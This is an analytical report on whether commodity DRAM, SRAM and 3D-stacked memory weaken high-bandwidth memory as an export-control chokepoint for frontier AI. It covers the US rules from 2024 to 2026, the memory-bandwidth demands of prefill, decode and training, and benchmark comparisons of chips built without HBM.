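# Whether other kinds of memory weaken high-bandwidth memory as a chokepoint for governing frontier AI

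## What high-bandwidth memory is and how governments use it to limit AI

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of computer memory that exchanges data with a processor much faster than the memory in an ordinary computer does. Each vertical stack of thin memory chips sits right beside the processor and connects to it through more than a thousand short wires. Nearly every leading chip for artificial intelligence (AI) uses HBM, and three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Since December 2024 the US government has restricted sales of HBM to China in order to limit how many AI chips Chinese firms can build.

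Such a restriction relies on a chokepoint, a stage in a supply chain where a few suppliers sell something that every buyer needs. The restriction works only while buyers lack a good substitute. But engineers can build AI chips around other kinds of memory, and researchers can design models that move less data in and out of memory. The more useful those alternatives become, the less a government gains by controlling HBM.

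### Why AI chips wait for data

An AI chip is a processor with a very large number of simple circuits that multiply and add in parallel. AI chips are often compared with the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Most of the numbers an AI chip's circuits need, including the model's weights (the billions of values it learned in training), do not fit on the processor, so they stay in separate memory chips until the processor fetches them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, measured in gigabytes or terabytes per second. If the circuits finish one batch of calculations before the next batch of numbers arrives, they sit idle.

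In 1994, William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for the problem that processors were gaining speed much faster than memory, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US export policy. AI has made this gap expensive. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that each advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a large data centre may hold 100,000 of them, so operators cannot afford to leave them waiting for data.

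The mechanism is easiest to see in inference, which is running a model after its training. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that for every token the GPU rereads the model's weights and a growing record of the conversation so far. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at about 3 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes about 27 milliseconds. If weights fill that memory and every token requires all of them, the chip can make at most about 37 passes a second, however fast it does arithmetic. Operators answer many users in the same pass, which produces more tokens per pass but does not raise this limit.

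### How HBM is built and how other memory differs

HBM is a form of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the main working memory of almost all computers. In an ordinary machine, the DRAM chips sit some distance from the processor on a circuit board, and data travels between them through fairly narrow channels. HBM makers start with similar silicon but etch tiny vertical holes through each die (a single chip) and fill them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry power and signals between layers. The makers then thin the dies and stack eight or twelve of them on a base die, which handles communication with the processor.

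A packaging company then mounts the finished stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin slab with much finer wiring than a circuit board can hold. In HBM3E, a recent generation, more than a thousand wires connect each stack to the processor, and the speed comes mostly from their number. Each wire carries data at what Patel and colleagues call a mediocre rate, but together they deliver far more data than any other memory package. The short distance between stack and processor also saves time and energy.

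The design has drawbacks. The vertical connections take up room on every die. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for the company's DDR4, a type of ordinary server memory. Defects add up as layers are stacked. If each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-layer stacks come out intact, and fewer than 90% of twelve-layer stacks do. Space beside the processor is also limited, since HBM can occupy only two of its four edges and the other two carry traffic to the rest of the system. AI Frontiers puts HBM at about half the production cost of an AI chip.

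Three kinds of memory matter as possible substitutes for HBM. Commodity DRAM, which lacks HBM's fast stack, includes DDR for servers, LPDDR for phones and GDDR for graphics cards. SRAM (static random-access memory) is built into the processor die. 3D-stacked DRAM sits directly above or below the processor, whereas HBM sits beside it.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Capacity | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | High: about 3 TB/s on an H100, 8 TB/s on the newer GPU in Nvidia's GB200 | 80 GB and 192 GB on those chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, about 97%; China's CXMT makes an older generation |
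| Commodity DRAM | Low per package | Large and cheap | The same three firms, and CXMT |
| SRAM | Very high | Very small for the area it takes | Whichever foundry makes the processor |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | Potentially above HBM | Limited by the processor's footprint and by heat | A DRAM maker together with a firm that can bond the dies |

A processor can read SRAM without going off the chip, but fitting a large model in SRAM requires spreading the model over many processors. Commodity DRAM stores a lot of data cheaply but transfers it slowly, so a chip that relies on it does better at tasks where arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory.

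3D-stacked DRAM could in principle be faster than HBM because its connections can cover the whole face of the processor, while HBM has to fit its wires through two edges. The densest version relies on hybrid bonding, which joins two dies copper to copper without solder. Patel and colleagues report that good yields are difficult and expensive to reach even for two layers, and that memory makers have repeatedly put off using hybrid bonding in HBM. DRAM also tolerates heat poorly, which is a problem when it sits on top of a hot processor.

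### Why rule-makers chose HBM

Three firms, all in the United States or allied countries, account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* attributes this concentration partly to years of weak demand. SK Hynix began developing HBM with the chip designer AMD in 2013 and at first earned almost nothing from it. Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because it saw little market. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, narrowed the gap with its rivals in ordinary memory but did not pursue HBM, probably for the same reason. When AI raised demand for HBM, China was several years behind.

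HBM is also a separate product until late in the manufacturing process. One company makes the processor, another makes the memory, and a packager joins them. A government can therefore stop the memory at a border without controlling the processor. It can't do this with SRAM, which is built into the processor die. Commodity DRAM does cross borders as a separate product, but phones, laptops and servers all depend on it, so a ban would disrupt much trade unrelated to advanced AI.

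Governments can use this position in three ways, which are easy to run together.

The simplest method is denial, in which a government stops a rival from buying HBM, or the tools for making it, so that the rival's processors lack fast memory. The United States did this with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls. The bureau reasoned that China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM, so a ban would slow China's attempt to supply itself. Denial affects only future purchases, and Chinese firms stockpiled millions of stacks before the ban took effect.

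Conditional supply allows HBM exports that meet set conditions. One example, in the same rule, is License Exception HBM, which lets American and allied exporters send some older HBM to packaging plants in China. The chip designer must buy the memory without going through a distributor, and the exporter must ship it directly to the packaging site. Unless a company from the United States or an allied country runs that site, the finished chips must return to the exporter, who checks that they contain as many HBM units as were sent. A discrepancy above 1% is a red flag, and the exporter must resolve it before sending more to that customer or site. If the exporter cannot resolve it, they must report it to the bureau within 60 days.

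Analysts can use HBM to estimate AI chip production without restricting the memory's supply. Nearly every advanced AI chip carries a known number of HBM stacks, so an analyst who can estimate a country's supply of stacks can also estimate how many chips it can finish. AI Frontiers expects Chinese firms to produce about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to the H100. It assumes eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield, and calls the result highly uncertain. This estimate works only if "dies" means complete stacks, since 7 million divided by eight, times 0.7, is about 612,000. If the dies were single memory layers in eight-high stacks, the same calculation would give about 77,000 chips. The method also misses chips that use no HBM, which matters more as substitutes improve.

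### Relative and absolute aims

Whether substitutes for high-bandwidth memory defeat a control depends on the control's aim. The aim may be relative, to keep one party's compute (its total capacity for AI calculation) far below another's, or absolute, to keep any party's compute below a fixed level.

Suppose one country has 100 units of compute and HBM controls hold a rival to 5. If the rival adds 5 more units with chips that use commodity DRAM, the first country's lead falls from twentyfold to tenfold. A government that wants to keep a large lead might well accept that. But if the controls were meant to keep the rival under 8 units, the level at which some dangerous project becomes feasible, they have failed, because the rival now has 10.

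US rules contain both kinds of reasoning. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the HBM control partly by China's military modernisation, a matter of rivalry between states. It also warned that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, a danger that a larger US lead would not reduce. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on finished chips, is more explicit about rivalry. Its conditions on sales to China are partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

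### The US rules from 2024 to 2026

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted the processor. A revision in October 2023, which Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) summarises, set the main thresholds in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The strictest tier covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if it is high enough relative to their area. These rules did not stop Chinese designers from buying HBM and attaching it to their own processors.

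A US rule that took effect on 2 December 2024 requires exporters to get a licence before sending HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. They also need a licence to sell HBM elsewhere to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in one of those places. Reviewers refuse these applications by default. The rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron because, as CSIS explains, the Korean firms make their chips with American equipment and the United States claims jurisdiction over the product. The rule also tightened controls on certain machines that etch through-silicon vias, which China would need to make HBM at home.

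The bureau defines the memory it controls by bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a stack or package in gigabytes a second divided by its area in square millimetres. The limit is 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, so a stack that covers 100 square millimetres would reach it at 200 gigabytes a second. A cap on bandwidth per stack would have been easy to evade by using more, smaller stacks, and dividing by area prevents this. The definition also covers DRAM that departs from the industry's formal HBM standard if its bandwidth density is high enough.

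Secondary accounts disagree about which generations of HBM are controlled. CSIS gives the country-wide density threshold as 3.3 and infers that HBM2, which dates from 2016, may still go to China subject to checks on who uses it and for what. It adds that officials confirmed this intention. The threshold in the rule itself is 2, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold." The 3.3 figure is the ceiling for License Exception HBM. A stack with a density between 2 and 3.3 is therefore controlled, but it can go to China without an individual licence if the sale meets the terms of the exception, which generally rule out putting the memory into a chip that exceeds the AI thresholds. CSIS is roughly right about the practical effect, but an exporter who assumed that controls begin at 3.3 would break the law.

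The December rule controls HBM shipped on its own, including a stack fixed to a simple interface die. It excludes HBM that a packager has already joined to a processor, provided that processing is the main function of the combined product. That product is instead subject to the thresholds for processors. The bureau considered those thresholds sufficient, but smugglers soon exploited the exclusion.

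The rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 loosened controls on finished chips. Licence applications for certain exports from the United States to China and Macau now receive case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP under 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total DRAM bandwidth is the data rate between a chip and all its DRAM, so replacing HBM with another type of DRAM of the same speed does not help a chip meet this limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The GPU in Nvidia's GB200 would not qualify, whatever its TPP, because its memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes a second.

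Applicants must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they ship. These conditions again restrict supply, but they apply to finished chips that already contain HBM, so Chinese buyers can get in an H200 the kind of memory that they cannot import as a bare stack. AI Frontiers attributes the decision partly to a wish to draw Chinese customers away from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and argues that this strategy needs strong HBM controls to keep Huawei's own products inferior.

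On 19 November 2026 the bureau published an interim final rule on remote access, which lets customers use chips without taking delivery of them. The rule took effect the same day (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the capacity between linked sites. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence.

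Twelve million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1% of the GPUs in a 100,000-GPU data centre. The conversion implies about 16,000 TPP per chip, so the January ceiling of 21,000 is roughly a third above the H100.

The November threshold does not include memory bandwidth, and the new data-centre control does not cover bare HBM stacks, which remain under the 2024 rule. The bureau added licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Controls In The Cloud*, an analysis published by the law firm Holland & Knight on 1 December 2026, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved entities. It notes an exemption for computing that serves only commercial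 recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. The rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme the government had never enforced. The public may comment until 19 January 2027.

### The dispute over HBM

People disagree about how much the control on HBM still achieves. Some argue that it still limits AI development where it matters most, in the training of frontier models, the most capable of their time. AI Frontiers expects Chinese production of HBM to fall far short of demand. Patel and colleagues argue that designs built on other memory perform worse, and that developers use every increase in HBM to build larger models, so the shortage always returns. Others respond that much of AI's economic and military value comes from running models (inference), that slower and cheaper memory can do a good part of that work, and that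 more efficient models keep reducing the memory needed for the rest. On this view, the control loses its force even without smuggling. Wang took a middle position in December 2024, predicting that controls would make Chinese progress slower and more expensive without stopping it. Much of the disagreement depends on how clearly training can be separated from inference, which is difficult because current training methods include inference, with models generating enormous numbers of trial answers.

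## How much memory speed each stage of AI work needs

How well other kinds of memory can replace HBM depends on the stage of AI work, because some stages need hundreds of times more data per calculation than others. Inference consists of prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt at once, and decode, in which it writes the answer one token at a time. Training starts with pretraining on a fixed body of text and other data. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores.

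### Operations per byte

Two ratios determine whether memory or arithmetic limits a task's speed. The task's ratio is the number of operations it performs (each multiplication or addition counts as one) divided by the number of bytes it reads from memory. The chip's ratio is its peak operations per second divided by the bytes per second that its memory delivers. If the task's ratio is lower than the chip's, the arithmetic circuits run out of data and memory limits the speed. If it is higher, arithmetic limits the speed, and faster memory would not speed up the task.

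*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a paper on running language models without a GPU, gives a small example. A processor that performs 1 trillion operations a second and reads 50 gigabytes a second has a figure of 20 operations per byte, so memory holds back any task that does less than 20 operations on each byte. The same rule gives the time a task takes, in a formula that appears in *EfficientRollout* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning:

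time ≈ the larger of (bytes ÷ bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

The formula assumes that the chip can read and calculate simultaneously. With a manufacturer's peak figures in it, the answer is a best case.

Both sides of the comparison depend on how many bits each number takes. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so a task does half as many operations per byte at 16 bits as at eight. Chips also tend to run at about half speed on 16-bit numbers, so the comparison often comes out the same. The figures below are for eight-bit numbers unless otherwise stated.

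### Prefill and decode in one example

A hypothetical model with 40 billion one-byte weights takes up 40 gigabytes. Each token passes through 60 layers and uses every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, which takes about 80 billion operations.

Besides the weights, the chip reads the record of the conversation so far, called the KV cache. In each layer, components called attention heads compare the current token with all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers per earlier token, a key and a value. The cache holds these lists. Suppose that the model has 8 KV heads per layer, with 128 numbers in each list, and that each number takes one byte. The cache then grows with every token by

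2 × 60 × 8 × 128 = 122,880 bytes,

or about 123 kilobytes, where the 2 stands for the key and the value. A conversation of 100,000 tokens has a cache of 12.3 gigabytes.

In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in a 2,000-token prompt together. It reads the 40 gigabytes of weights once and uses each weight 2,000 times, performing 160 trillion operations, or 4,000 per byte read.

Decode, by contrast, is limited by memory speed. Suppose the chip is continuing four conversations at once, each already 100,000 tokens long. To add one token to each, it reads the weights (40 gigabytes) and all four caches (49 gigabytes). It performs about 320 billion operations with the weights, or roughly 4 for each of the 89 billion bytes it reads. Arithmetic on the caches adds a few more per byte, but the chip can do hundreds in the time it takes to read one. At 1.6 terabytes a second, reading 89 gigabytes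 takes 56 milliseconds, so each conversation gains at most 18 tokens a second. At 4 terabytes a second, the limit is 45.

Those two bandwidths are those of Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT, which have different memory but use the same processor die and, Huawei says, perform 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, thinks that the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, while the 950DT needs HBM. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion eight-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure relies on skipping zeros in the data. Without that, the figure is half as large.

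| Chip | Eight-bit operations a second | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte | Prefill, 2,000 tokens | Decode, four conversations of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 1.6 TB/s | 625 | 0.16 s | 18 steps/s |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | about 590 | 0.08 s | does not fit in 80 GB |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 trillion | 4 TB/s | 250 | 0.16 s | 45 steps/s |

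The 950DT has faster memory than the 950PR, which makes it two and a half times as fast at decode but no faster at prefill. The table also shows that the 950PR, though slower than the H100, has about as much memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed.

A slower processor needs less memory bandwidth for prefill. To prefill that 2,000-token prompt at full speed, a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second needs only 250 gigabytes a second from its memory, while one ten times as fast needs 2.5 terabytes a second. Export controls that keep Chinese processors slow therefore also make it easier for Chinese designers to do without HBM in prefill. But in decode, a chip has to read the same number of bytes for each new token whatever its processor's speed, so half the bandwidth means about half as many tokens a second.

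Operators can raise decode's ratio of operations to bytes by serving more conversations in each step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, puts decode for a single user at one or two operations per byte and calls this batching the standard remedy. But conversations cannot share their caches. In the example, each extra conversation of 100,000 tokens adds 80 billion operations and 12.3 gigabytes of reading, so the ratio never gets far above 6.5. With conversations of 2,000 tokens the ceiling is about 325, but the 950DT would need about 540 of them at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. The weights and caches together would then take 172 gigabytes, and the chip has only 144.

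### Models that use only some of their weights

Many leading models, unlike the one in the example, are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but each weight the chip reads is used for fewer tokens.

According to *The qs Inequality* (2026), the number of tokens that share one reading of an expert equals the number of tokens in the batch times the fraction of experts that each token uses. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token, so a 2,000-token prompt sends an average of 125 tokens to each expert. Prefill then performs about 250 operations per byte of expert weights, compared with 4,000 in the example. The 950PR can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so memory speed would limit prefill on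 that chip.

The chip still has to read most experts from memory, even for short prompts. *EStream* (2026), a study of such models on phones, found that prompts of only 512 tokens used 80% to 98% of the experts across all layers. An operator can restore the ratio by prefilling more tokens at once. On the 950PR, a model like Qwen3-235B needs about 5,000 tokens, from one long prompt or several shorter ones. A busy service can reach that number easily, but it is harder for a service with few users and short prompts.

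*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) calculates the equivalent threshold for the GPU in Nvidia's GB200, which performs 10,000 trillion four-bit operations and reads 8 terabytes from memory each second, or 1,250 operations per byte. It concludes that each expert must receive at least 1,418 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit, whereas services that have to answer quickly supply a few hundred. However, the formula seems to count each four-bit number as a full byte. Counting it as half a byte lowers the threshold to about 430 tokens, so those services may be much closer to it than the paper suggests.

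The problem may be worse in newer models. *Sieve* (2026) compared several mixture-of-experts models and found that memory speed limited almost none of the experts in Mixtral, an older model, once a batch reached 64. In newer models, memory speed still limited a notable share of experts at large batch sizes. Prefill is therefore easiest to move off HBM when the model is dense (every token uses every weight) or when many tokens can be processed together.

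### Pretraining

Pretraining resembles prefill because the model reads long stretches of text at once. After this forward pass, a backward pass computes how each weight should change (the gradients), and an optimiser applies the changes. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the example model needs about 240 billion operations per token.

Elango and colleagues trained some of their test models on 768 sequences of 8,192 tokens between updates, about 6.3 million tokens. If 64 groups of eight Ascend 950PRs share such a batch, each group gets 12 sequences, and the arithmetic takes about 3 seconds at peak speed. If the group handles one sequence at a time, reading the weights and adding up the gradients moves about 3 terabytes through memory, and the optimiser's update moves about 1 terabyte more. The eight chips can move those 4 terabytes in about 0.3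 seconds. By this estimate, pretraining does about 6,000 operations per byte, ten times what the 950PR needs for its memory to keep up with its arithmetic.

That count leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores and the backward pass reads again. Their traffic grows with the batch, so a bigger batch does not reduce the traffic per token. In Elango and colleagues' formula, which covers only the forward pass, the ratio for one expert levels off at around 2,200 operations per byte as more tokens arrive (about 4,500 if each four-bit number takes half a byte). Both values are well above the GB200's 1,250.

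Memory capacity is a more likely constraint. For each weight, a common optimiser stores two running averages and a precise copy of the weight, each taking four bytes. For the example model this comes to 480 gigabytes, twelve times the size of the weights, before any activations. Eight 950PRs hold about 1,000 gigabytes and eight H100s hold 640. When the data does not fit, developers can discard activations and recalculate them later, which takes extra computation, or move the optimiser's data to other memory. Patel and colleagues note that developers drop these techniques as soon as new chips bring more HBM. Commodity DRAM can supply capacity well, so this constraint does not favour HBM as strongly as decode does.

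Each of the 64 groups calculates its own gradients, and the groups must then average them over the network. To do so, each chip sends about 20 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) assumes a speed of 50 gigabytes a second between machines for the H100. At that speed the exchange takes 0.4 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the arithmetic. If the same batch were spread over ten times as many chips, the arithmetic would take 0.3 seconds and the exchange would still take 0.4, so the network would limit the speed and faster memory would not help.

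Mixture-of-experts models put more load on the network because tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts. For Qwen3-235B on 64 of the GB200's GPUs, Elango and colleagues calculate that with large batches this traffic takes about nine times as long as the arithmetic, assuming four-bit arithmetic at peak speed. If the processors were a tenth as fast and the links were the same, the traffic and the arithmetic would take about equal time.

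Epoch AI points out that frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale the arithmetic circuits sit idle waiting for data. Much of that data comes from other chips, so the idle time is not evidence that pretraining needs HBM. Still, the case for pretraining without HBM rests on calculations at peak speeds, not on a measured run on a chip like the 950PR. Huawei's own plans also weaken that case. The roadmap in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* assigns the 950PR to prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT to decode and training. This may be because Huawei wants one chip that can handle every part of training, including the parts that resemble decode.

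Much of reinforcement learning is decode, which needs a lot of memory bandwidth for the arithmetic it does. The model has to write each attempt, token by token, before learning from it. *EfficientRollout* reports that these rollouts took nearly 70% of the running time on average. The steps that update the model process many tokens in parallel and make better use of the arithmetic circuits. A developer who moves effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore needs more memory bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic.

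### What measurements show

There is fairly strong evidence that prefill uses little of HBM's bandwidth. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HBM Is Not All You Need*, ran four sizes of the dense Qwen3 model, from 4 billion to 32 billion weights, on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. While the chip read prompts of about 4,000 tokens, 97% of its HBM bandwidth went unused, and at 16,000 tokens more than 99% did.

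They then gave the same work to four accelerators from Tenstorrent, which use GDDR. On the 32-billion-weight model, the four cards together ran prefill 1.33 to 1.38 times as fast as one A100 for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, and 1.19 times as fast at 8,000. The A100 was slightly faster from 16,000 tokens up. Each Tenstorrent card costs about $1,300, roughly a tenth the price of an A100. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the four cards have more than eight times the A100's nominal arithmetic speed, in a coarser number format. That advantage produced only a modest lead, but the results do show that chips with cheap memory can be competitive at prefill.

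Zhang and colleagues reached a more cautious result by simulating an H100 with reduced memory bandwidth. The simulated chip processed two 1,024-token prompts with BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion weights. Prefill took 17% longer with 40% less bandwidth, and 32% longer at 1.5 terabytes a second, which is less than half the original. Neither cut should have slowed prefill if 97% of the bandwidth were spare at every moment.

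Both results can be right, because prefill is a series of different operations. The big matrix multiplications do thousands of operations per byte, but steps such as normalisation, which rescales each layer's numbers, do very few. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the slowdown to those steps. Measurements in *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) fit this account, with prefill hitting peak bandwidth only briefly and running far below it the rest of the time, while decode stays near the peak throughout. A single ratio for all of prefill hides those bursts. So a chip without HBM loses a moderate amount of speed in prefill, and it loses less if its processor is slower, as the 950PR's is.

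For decode, the simple calculation predicts that each step takes at least as long as the bytes of weights and cache divided by the bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested this on four Nvidia GPUs, two with HBM and two with GDDR, each serving one conversation on models of 7 to 8 billion weights. In the main test, the L4, a small GDDR card, reached 81% of the speed its memory allows, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast.

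Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the host computer takes to launch each small piece of work on the GPU, which is a larger share of each step on a fast chip. Recording the whole sequence of launches once and replaying it made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, which supports this explanation. But the H100 still reached only about a third of its limit, so something else must account for the rest. Chen's models are also small enough that the H100 could in principle finish a step in about 4 milliseconds, so a delay of a few milliseconds makes up much of the total time. The same delay would matter much less in the worked example, where a step takes at least 22 milliseconds even at 4 terabytes a second. HBM's advantage in decode is therefore smaller than the bandwidth figures suggest for a small model with one user, but probably closer to them for a large model with long conversations.

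Decode needs bandwidth, which SRAM can supply instead of HBM. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) compares an A100 with a rack of 72 Groq cards, which keep the whole model in SRAM. Both ran Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. With one user, the Groq rack generated about 330 tokens a second and the A100 about 80. Once the A100 served more than four users at once, its total output passed the rack's. With 32 users, the A100 generated 2,144 tokens a second in short conversations and 553 in long ones.

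The operations-per-byte figures explain part of this. At 16-bit precision, the A100 can do about 195 operations for each byte its memory delivers, and a Groq card about 2.3, which is close to what decode needs. But the rack's combined memory is about 3,600 times as fast as the A100's, and its decode was only four times as fast, so something other than memory must have limited its speed. The rack also holds only about 15 gigabytes, barely enough for this model and a single conversation. In prefill, the A100 processed up to 16,322 tokens a second and the rack fewer than 400, but the Groq software fed in the prompt one token at a time, so that gap is weak evidence about SRAM. Nvidia has since bought Groq's inference technology for $20 billion, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), and built an SRAM-based chip without HBM into its Vera Rubin platform.

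### Splitting prefill from decode

An operator can act on these differences by running prefill on one set of chips and decode on another. After processing the prompt, the first set sends the KV cache over the network to the second, which generates the answer. In the worked example, a 2,000-token prompt leaves a cache of about 246 megabytes. A 10-gigabyte-per-second link moves it in 25 milliseconds, about 15% of the time the 950PR spends on prefill. The share stays roughly the same for longer prompts, since the cache and the arithmetic grow at about the same rate. Wei and colleagues report a similar overhead, 10% to 15%, when the transfer waits for prefill to finish. Their system avoids most of this delay by sending each layer's part of the cache while the chip is still working on later layers.

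They paired the four Tenstorrent cards for prefill with one A100 for decode and compared this with two A100s that split the work the same way. They measured how many requests a second each system could serve while keeping at least 90% of them within set time limits. With the models of 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, the mixed system served 1.85 to 3.2 times as many requests, and 3 to 4.8 times as many per dollar of hardware. With the smallest model, it served only 24 requests a second, while the two A100s served 45.6. The prompts in that test had only 512 tokens, which one A100 could read in tens of milliseconds.

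Some of the gain comes from the extra hardware rather than from splitting the stages. Wei and colleagues also tried sending each whole request to either the A100 or the Tenstorrent cards, dividing the requests optimally between them. For the largest model, splitting the stages beat that arrangement by only about 10%. They also turned off prefix caching, which lets a service reuse the cache of text it has already read, such as earlier turns of a conversation. With caching on, there would be less prefill to hand to cheap chips.

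How much HBM an operator saves by running prefill on chips without it depends on the length of prompts and answers. Zhang and colleagues simulated services that handle 70 requests a second with BLOOM, using request records from Microsoft. For coding requests, with a median prompt of 1,500 tokens and a median answer of 13, the service needed 36 machines with eight H100s each when every machine handled both stages, and 25 when separate H100 machines handled prefill and decode. Using 18 machines of GDDR-based prefill chips and 7 of decode chips, which carry as much HBM as an H100, the service did the same work as with those 25 H100 machines but needed 72% less HBM. For chat, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and answers of 129, 8 prefill and 17 decode machines replaced 23 H100 machines that already split the stages, and used 26% less HBM.

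The GDDR-based chip in that study was designed for prefill, but it also ran decode at 80% of the modelled H100's speed on average, with 61% of the bandwidth. An operator short of HBM could therefore use prefill chips for decode when demand shifts, at some loss of speed. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), another simulation study, likewise finds that the benefit of dividing the stages among specialised chips depends on the model and on the ratio of prompt length to answer length. The coding requests save so much HBM because their answers are short. Models that reason at length before answering, or that write many trial answers for reinforcement learning, shift the balance toward decode, which still needs HBM.

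## Chips that run AI without HBM

Chip designers have built processors around each of the three possible substitutes (commodity DRAM, SRAM and 3D-stacked DRAM), but HBM is still the norm. Hadidi (2026) catalogued 39 accelerators (processors built for AI work) in the simulation study *Should You Split Decode?*. Twenty-four are GPUs or custom chips that use HBM, five rely on commodity DRAM and five on SRAM. Two have 3D-stacked or in-memory designs, and neither had reached the market. The simulation results also suggest why designers put so much effort into bandwidth. With the layout of the decode work held fixed, doubling a chip's memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 39% to 49%, while doubling its arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8%.

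### Commodity DRAM on the circuit board

GDDR packages sit on the circuit board around the processor and have far fewer data wires than HBM, so each wire has to carry data much faster. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a server card on sale since 2025, has 512 data wires and reads its 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 at 1,597 gigabytes a second, according to Nvidia's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025). Each wire carries about 25 gigabits a second, but the card's total bandwidth is only about half that of an H100.

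The card has more memory than an H100, so it can hold the four long conversations from the earlier decode example, which were too big for an H100. It would generate at most 18 tokens a second for each, the same as on Huawei's Ascend 950PR. That is faster than most people read, but slow for software agents that write thousands of tokens before they act.

LPDDR is slower per wire than GDDR but uses little power and comes in large sizes, so a card can carry a lot of it. Qualcomm and Intel have both announced inference cards that use LPDDR. Qualcomm's *AI200* page lists 768 gigabytes per card, four times the capacity of the GPU in Nvidia's GB200. Intel's Crescent Island can take up to 480 gigabytes, though the reference design has 160.

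Cards with this much capacity and this little bandwidth suit mixture-of-experts models that serve few users at a time. Such a card can store all of Qwen3-235B but reads only a sixteenth of the experts for each token. If nearly all the weights are experts and each weight takes one byte, generating a token for a single user means reading about 15 gigabytes. A card that reads 684 gigabytes a second, the figure in leaks about Crescent Island, could generate about 46 tokens a second this way. If a large batch of conversations uses every expert, each step has to read all 235 gigabytes, which takes about a third of a second. The operator then has to choose between slow answers and small batches, which make each token expensive. HBM's higher bandwidth avoids most of this tradeoff.

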